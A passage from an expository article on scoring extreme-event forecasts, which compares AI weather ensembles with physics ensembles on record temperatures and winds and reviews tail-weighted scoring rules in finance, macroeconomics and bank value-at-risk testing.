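Heat records happened 48% more often than the physics ensemble predicted, but almost exactly as often as WeatherNext 2 predicted. Both AI models were also nearly right about how far temperatures would exceed the record. The last column covers only records that happened, so forecasting too many records can improve a model's score there. The corrected physics ensemble does as well as WeatherNext 2 in that column, but its occurrence ratio of 0.72 means it forecast about 39% more records than occurred.

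The result depends on which dataset is treated as the truth. Not every grid cell has a thermometer, so researchers use reconstructions that combine observations with a physics model. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues used the starting conditions of HRES, which Google DeepMind had also used to fine-tune WeatherNext 2. These contain 795,818 record-breaking cases for 2022, each for one grid cell at one time. ERA5, the reconstruction that Zhang and colleagues used to define records, contains 622,799, and only 317,268 cases appear in both.

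Using ERA5's smaller count with the same forecasts would lower the occurrence ratios by about a fifth, to roughly 0.76 for WeatherNext 2 and 1.16 for the physics ensemble, assuming the counts differ by the same proportion at this forecast range. WeatherNext 2 would then be forecasting too many records. Under ERA5, the physics ensemble also has the better Brier score for records three days ahead.

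Wessel, Spuler and colleagues therefore checked the forecasts against observations from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 again beat the physics ensemble. Its Brier score for records was 10% better three days ahead and 19% better three and a half days ahead. This is better evidence of its advantage than the results against either reconstruction, though half of the station records were still above all 64 members of its ensemble.

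### Beyond the old record

Forecasting an event that breaks a record by a tenth of a degree hardly tests whether a model can extrapolate beyond its training data. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) raised the threshold in steps, up to two standard deviations of the local yearly extremes above the old record. They compared four AI ensembles with the physics ensemble over land in 2022, on a coarser grid and with ERA5 as the truth.

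For heat two days ahead, the AI models' threshold-weighted CRPS was 18% to 34% better than the physics ensemble's at the old record, and 55% to 62% better at the highest threshold. Their advantage on cold records also mostly persisted. For wind two days ahead, three of the four models were 16% to 19% better at the old record, and the fourth was 29% worse. At the highest threshold ten days ahead, WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast were about 5% worse than the physics ensemble. Only ArchesWeatherGen outperformed the physics ensemble on wind throughout.

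WeatherNext 2's growing advantage on heat is weak evidence that it can predict the worst heatwaves. Two days ahead, about 99% of its improvement at the old record came from cases where no record occurred. It gave less probability to records that didn't happen, while its loss on those that did was almost unchanged. On the cases that passed the highest threshold, it did worse than the physics ensemble, though there were only 28 of them. The physics ensemble was easy to beat overall at that threshold, because it forecast more than eight times as many such extremes as ERA5 shows. Avoiding false alarms is a real skill, but a warning service also needs to know whether a model can predict the extremes that do occur. The results for cold are better evidence of that skill. Two days ahead, WeatherNext 2's average tail loss on the cases that passed the highest cold threshold was about half the physics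 ensemble's.

These results are good evidence that AI forecasts aren't generally capped at local records, but they don't refute everything Zhang and colleagues found. When Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined the single-number forecasts for 2020, changing only the reconstruction reversed the rankings on temperature records. But HRES had smaller errors on observed wind records whichever reconstruction they used. Selecting cases by their outcomes may explain some of that advantage, and it's unclear from their study whether the AI models also have a real weakness with wind.

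### Does CRPS training make forecasts overconfident?

The asymmetry theorems gave some reason to expect that forecasts fitted with the CRPS would be too narrow, since the CRPS penalises a forecast that is too narrow less than one that is too wide by the same factor. The temperature fits from 2005 and 2018 were narrower under the CRPS, and the linear wind model had too light a tail. WeatherNext 2 doesn't fit this pattern, which is why Wessel, Spuler and colleagues call its good calibration on heat records notable.

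Results at the highest heat threshold in *Beyond the record* allow a rough comparison of training methods. Google DeepMind trained WeatherNext 2 on the fair CRPS, and U-Cast's developers used the same score for the final stage of training. The other two models were trained to generate weather from noise. The occurrence ratios below are for forecasts two days ahead.

| Model | Trained on the CRPS? | Occurrence ratio |
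|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | yes | 1.47 |
| U-Cast | yes, in the final stage | 0.45 |
| ArchesWeatherGen | no | 1.56 |
| GenCast-mini | no | 0.40 |

Within each type, one model forecast too few extremes and the other too many, so the training score doesn't predict the direction of the error. The exact ratios are unreliable because they come from 28 cases, some probably from the same heatwaves. For wind ten days ahead, WeatherNext 2 erred in the opposite direction, forecasting more than five times as many of the most extreme cases as occurred.

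This is consistent with the theorems, which concern forecasts that are wrong by a given factor. A large network trained on decades of global weather may make only small errors, so training on the CRPS may distort its forecasts only slightly. The fair version of the score also removes the bias towards narrow ensembles. CRPS training therefore risks overconfidence when the model is too simple or has too little data, but overconfidence isn't inevitable. None of these studies trained the same large weather model on likelihood, so they can't show whether the log score would have produced better tail forecasts.

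### Why catastrophes are different

That risk is greatest for forecasts of catastrophes. The nearly 800,000 record cases in one year overstate the evidence, because a single heatwave covers many grid cells for several days, but they still provide far more evidence than Cirillo and Taleb's 72 epidemics. With only 72 cases, a developer can't train a large network on the tail or check its occurrence ratio with any precision.

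A local record can also fall within the range of an AI model's training data. London broke its heat record on 19 July 2022, but global weather data already included similar temperatures from many hotter places. Van Velthoven and colleagues make this point about their own results. By contrast, a model that forecasts a pandemic worse than any in history has no comparable examples from elsewhere to learn from.

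Weather forecasters can often anticipate a record because their models start from the current state of the atmosphere. The forecast probability of a record can rise from almost zero to a substantial chance within days. The CRPS works well over that range, since forecasts of 20% and 60% receive very different scores. But the forecast probability of a global catastrophe within the next ten years may never leave the range between 0.1% and 1%, where the CRPS hardly distinguishes one probability from another.

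Temperature errors and epidemic tolls differ even more in their tails. Gebetsberger and colleagues found a tail exponent of about 9 for temperature, which means that, far out in the tail, an error ten times as large is about a billion times as rare. Under Cirillo and Taleb's estimate, an epidemic toll ten times as large is only about four times as rare. A heatwave that exceeds the forecast by 5 degrees adds at most 5 degrees to one day's CRPS, so it can't outweigh a year of other forecasts the way one pandemic can. Heavy rain and tropical cyclones would be a closer comparison, but they are also rarer, and Wessel, Spuler and colleagues leave open whether AI models can forecast ones more extreme than any in the historical record.

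## Evidence from finance and economics

Researchers who forecast stock returns mostly use the log score, partly because their models already produce densities. The standard family of models, GARCH, relies on the fact that wild days tend to follow wild days. It forecasts the variance h of tomorrow's return from today's:

h(tomorrow) = ω + α × (today's return − μ)² + β × h(today)

Here μ is the average return, and ω, α and β are constants. Suppose the constants are 0.02, 0.08 and 0.9, returns are in per cent, and μ is near zero. The typical standard deviation is then 1%. If the market falls 3% on a day when the forecast standard deviation is 1%, the forecast standard deviation for the next day rises to 1.28%. Under a normal curve, the chance of another fall of at least 3% rises from 0.13% to about 1%. Forecasters also choose a normal or heavier-tailed density, and usually fit the whole model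 by maximum likelihood.

Another attraction of the log score is statistical power. When one of two forecasts is exactly right, the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that the most powerful test between them uses the difference in their total log scores. Economists usually compare forecasts with the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average score difference by its standard error and works with any score. Lerch and colleagues point out that when this test uses the log score, it has the same form as the most powerful test, except that it estimates the critical value from the data. Twenty years of trading also provide about 5,000 outcomes, far more than most forecasters of rare events have.

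### A tail test that favoured heavy tails

Risk managers care mainly about large losses. Amisano and Giacomini (2007), in *Comparing density forecasts via weighted likelihood ratio tests*, therefore multiply each log score by a weight that depends on the outcome, so users can focus on one region of the distribution. They applied the method to US inflation.

Weighting the score by outcome makes it improper, for the same reason that judging forecasters only on disasters does. *Partial Likelihood-Based Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts in Tails* (Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk, 2008) compares a standard normal forecast with a Student's t forecast that has the same mean and variance but heavier tails. The t density is higher everywhere beyond about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. If only outcomes below −3 count, the t forecast scores better on every one, so the normal forecast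 can't win even when it is correct.

Diks and colleagues simulated records of 2,000 normal outcomes with a threshold of −2.5, and the incorrect t forecast almost always got the better weighted score. At thresholds where the wrong forecast scored better, it won the test more often with 2,000 outcomes than with 500. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, also warn that forecasters can hedge against the weighted likelihood test, and propose the threshold-weighted CRPS instead. Diks and colleagues propose the conditional and censored likelihood scores as replacements.

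They tried these on daily returns of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They compared two GARCH models that differed only in the shape of the density, which was Student's t in one and Laplace in the other. Each model used the previous 2,000 days to forecast the next day, giving 5,115 forecasts in total. The table shows the t forecast's average advantage per day, with the test statistic in brackets. A statistic above about 2 or below about -2 is significant at the 5% level.

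| Score | Worst 5% of days | Worst 1% of days |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted log score | −0.0053 (−4.8) | −0.0032 (−3.8) |
| Conditional likelihood | 0.0016 (2.3) | 0.0008 (1.8) |
| Censored likelihood | 0.0016 (1.5) | 0.0012 (1.4) |

The improper score strongly prefers the Laplace forecast, and both proper ones prefer the t forecast.

To find out which forecast was right, Diks and colleagues checked each one's value at risk, the standard measure of loss in banking. A 99% value at risk is the loss that should be exceeded on 1% of days if the forecast is right. Losses exceeded the t forecast's figure on 1.04% of days and the Laplace forecast's on 0.55%. At the 95% level, the rates were 5.3% and 4.1%. The Laplace forecast therefore overstated the risk, and a bank that followed it would have spent too much on protection.

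The proper scores favored the better model, but even with twenty years of data, the difference in the censored likelihood score was not conclusive. The data also missed the worst days, since they began in December 1987, six weeks after the S&P 500 lost about a fifth of its value in a day, and ended in March 2008, six months before Lehman Brothers collapsed.

Those days could have mattered a lot, because which tail is heavier depends on the distance from the mean. The fitted t distributions mostly had a tail exponent slightly above 6. With an exponent of 6, the Laplace density is higher between about 2 and 6 standard deviations below the mean, and the t density is higher beyond that. A single fall of ten standard deviations would have added 2.3 points to the t forecast's lead, which was about 8 points over all 5,115 days. The study tested the forecasts mainly on moderately bad days.

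### Combining forecasts

Since every model of returns is wrong somewhere, forecasters often average the densities of several. The weights depend on the score used to choose them. *Combining density forecasts using focused scoring rules* (Opschoor, van Dijk and van der Wel, 2017) gives an example in which the true distribution has a standard deviation of 2 below zero and 1 above it. The available forecasts are two normal curves centred on zero, with standard deviations of 2 and 1. The log score gives the wider curve two thirds of the weight, while the censored likelihood score for the lower tail gives that curve all of it. Using only the wider curve fits large losses better but gains worse.

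Opschoor and colleagues combined 18 models of daily returns on four stock indexes, using data from 2000 to 2013. Each day they chose the weights that would have scored best over the previous 750 forecasts, separately for the log score, the censored likelihood score and the threshold-weighted CRPS. They compared the results with equal weights. The two tail scores covered either the worst 15% or the worst 25% of past returns, which makes eight comparisons across the four indexes.

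They compared the combinations using a procedure that eliminates any forecast significantly worse than the rest. Under the censored likelihood score, the weights chosen using that score survived all eight comparisons. The weights chosen using the CRPS and those chosen using the log score each survived four, and equal weights survived one. This test favored the censored likelihood weights because the same score was used to choose and judge them, but they also survived every comparison under the ordinary log score, where the CRPS weights survived only one. Under the threshold-weighted CRPS, the procedure eliminated none of the combinations.

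Value at risk provides a more independent check. The table shows how many days had losses beyond the 99% value at risk.

| Weights chosen by | S&P 500 | Dow Jones | FTSE | Nikkei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censored likelihood, worst 15% | 25 | 22 | 28 | 17 |
| Censored likelihood, worst 25% | 25 | 21 | 23 | 18 |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS, worst 15% | 31 | 28 | 23 | 11 |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS, worst 25% | 28 | 26 | 25 | 14 |
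| Log score | 31 | 25 | 20 | 19 |
| Equal weights | 21 | 15 | 24 | 11 |
| (expected if correct) | 19 | 19 | 19 | 18 |

With the 15% tail, the number of days with excess losses differed from the expected number by an average of 4.9 for the censored likelihood weights and 8.1 for the CRPS weights. With the 25% tail, the averages were 3.3 and 6.6. Only the censored likelihood weights passed all the tests of whether the excess losses had the right frequency and were unpredictable.

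This is moderate evidence for the censored likelihood score. With 19 expected cases, a correct forecast would often be off by four or five cases, and the two American indexes move almost together. Equal weighting was off by only 4.5 days on average but did badly on the tail scores. Another simple scheme, which weights each model by its past log score, also survived all eight tail comparisons, but its value-at-risk estimates were too cautious for the Nikkei.

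The CRPS probably did worse because squaring makes errors deep in the tail count for little. Suppose one forecast gives the worst 1% of outcomes a probability of 0.5%, and another gives the worst 15% a probability of 13.5%. When these are scored as yes/no forecasts, the error at 15% gets nine times the Brier penalty of the error at 1%, but half the log penalty. A CRPS that covers the worst 15% of returns therefore mostly measures accuracy near the threshold, while value at risk depends on the 1% point. For the S&P 500, the CRPS gave a very large weight to a model with normal tails between 2009 and 2011, while the censored likelihood score favored models with heavier tails.

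Other work on returns suggests that tail scores can reveal differences that a whole-distribution score misses. Hoogerheide, Ardia and Corré, in *Stock index returns' density prediction using GARCH models*, compared Bayesian estimation with another way of estimating the same models for the S&P 500 and the Nikkei. They found no significant difference over the whole density, but Bayesian estimation was significantly better in the loss tail, probably because it averages over many plausible parameter values, which raises the forecast probability of extreme losses. *Localizing strictly proper scoring rules* (2025) reports that censored scores typically rule out more models than other methods of focusing on a region of the distribution.

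### Growth and inflation

Economists who forecast whole economies have much less data. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US GDP growth and inflation over 106 quarters, from 1985 to mid-2011. The simplest predicts each quantity from its own recent values, and the second also lets its coefficients and volatility change over time. The other two are versions of these that model growth, inflation, unemployment and interest rates together.

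The simple model with changing volatility had the best CRPS and the best log score for both quantities, at both one and four quarters ahead. The two scores ranked all the models the same way in three of these four cases. In the fourth, growth one quarter ahead, the rankings differed only in which model came second.

Judging the models only on the worst outcomes, about a tenth of the quarters, moved the model with changing volatility from first to last under the log score for growth four quarters ahead. It also made all four models appear to forecast inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which makes no sense.

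The original winner came first again in most cases under the threshold-weighted CRPS, which uses every quarter. For forecasts one quarter ahead, its tail score was 16% better than the basic model's for low growth and 31% better for high inflation. But it tied with another model for low growth four quarters ahead, and the evidence for differences between models was generally weaker than under the ordinary CRPS.

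The study can't show whether a tail version of the log score would have done better. Lerch and colleagues calculated the log score by treating each simulated forecast as a normal curve with the same mean and variance. This approximation ignores the shape of the tail, so getting that shape right doesn't improve a model's score. They also show that the approximation would make the censored likelihood score, a tail version of the log score, improper.

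Economists call a low quantile of future GDP growth "growth at risk". If the quantile is the 5% point, growth should fall below it about five times in 106 quarters, which is too few to distinguish good tail forecasts from fairly bad ones. One response is to change which errors the score penalises most. *Proper Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts with Asymmetric Loss Functions* (Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini, 2023) proposes a score related to the CRPS that treats errors in the two directions differently, and applies it to US employment growth and commodity prices around the Covid-19 pandemic. Such a score can reflect a policymaker's priorities, but it doesn't increase the number of recessions available for testing forecasts.

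### How supervisors test banks

Bank supervisors don't usually score whole distributions. The Basel accords, the international rules on bank capital, let banks calculate value at risk with their own models if the supervisor approves. The supervisor then counts the days on which losses exceed that figure. A bank with up to four such days in 250 stays in the "green zone" and faces no penalty.

This test is easy to run and needs only one number per day from the bank, but it is weak. A correct 99% value at risk stays in the green zone 89% of the time. If losses exceed the reported value at risk on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, it still stays in the green zone 44% of the time.

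Only counting how often losses exceed the value at risk also rewards uninformative forecasts. A bank could report a very high value at risk on 99% of days, chosen at random, and an extremely low one on the rest. Losses would exceed the reported value about 1% of the time, and the excess losses wouldn't cluster. Opschoor and colleagues use a stricter test that would catch this, because it also checks whether the reported values predict when losses exceed them.

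A proper score for quantiles would catch it too. If v is the return that marks the 99% value at risk and y is the actual return, the loss is

- 0.01 × (y − v) if y is at or above v
- 0.99 × (v − y) if y is below v

The expected loss is lowest when v is the true 1% quantile. The CRPS is twice the average of the corresponding loss over all quantiles, so this score is one component of a distance-sensitive score. Opschoor and colleagues found no significant differences when they applied it to their combinations. They warn that it can favour forecasts so cautious that losses never exceed them, but on average such forecasts score worse than the true quantile, because the small daily penalty keeps growing as v moves away from ordinary returns.

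The main weakness of value at risk is that it doesn't measure how large the losses beyond it are. Two banks can both have a 99% value at risk of $10 million even if one would typically lose $12 million on its worst days and the other $500 million. Expected shortfall, the average loss on days when losses exceed the value at risk, distinguishes them. In Diks and colleagues' study, a test of expected shortfall at the 99% level narrowly rejected the Laplace forecast, which predicted an average loss of 3.5% on such days, but did not reject the t forecast, which predicted 3.1%.

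The Basel Committee's newer rules base capital on expected shortfall, although supervisors still count value-at-risk violations to test the models. Expected shortfall is difficult to evaluate because no score for it alone is lowest on average at the correct value, though it can be scored jointly with value at risk. It is also an average over very few days, so one crash can dominate it. It does not describe how losses are distributed around that average, which a censored likelihood score would test.

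### Why the two fields chose different scores

Researchers in finance and meteorology agree that a score for extremes must use all the outcomes. In both fields, using ordinary scores sometimes produced forecasts with badly wrong tails. Results for the threshold-weighted CRPS differ between the fields. Using it roughly halved the tail errors of the UK wind models but produced poor weights for stock returns.

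That contrast doesn't show that wind and returns need different scores. The wind study used the score to train models, with a threshold exceeded by about 2.5% of observations. Opschoor and colleagues used it to choose weights for finished models, and their tail covered at least 15% of returns. The less extreme threshold alone could explain why the CRPS put too little emphasis on the largest losses.

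Weather and finance seem to use different scores mostly because their forecasts take different forms. Weather ensembles have no density, while GARCH models produce a formula for one. The choice of score changes when the form does. Lerch and colleagues' economic models produced simulations, and they used the CRPS for the tail. Gebetsberger and colleagues' temperature forecasts were densities, and fitting by likelihood worked as well as fitting by CRPS when the distribution was suitable.

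Meteorologists chose the CRPS partly because it resists outliers, which a faulty thermometer can produce. This resistance is less useful in finance, because exchanges record closing prices almost without error. A 20% fall in a stock index is nearly always real, and a score that reacts strongly to it gives weight to the event that risk managers most need to forecast.
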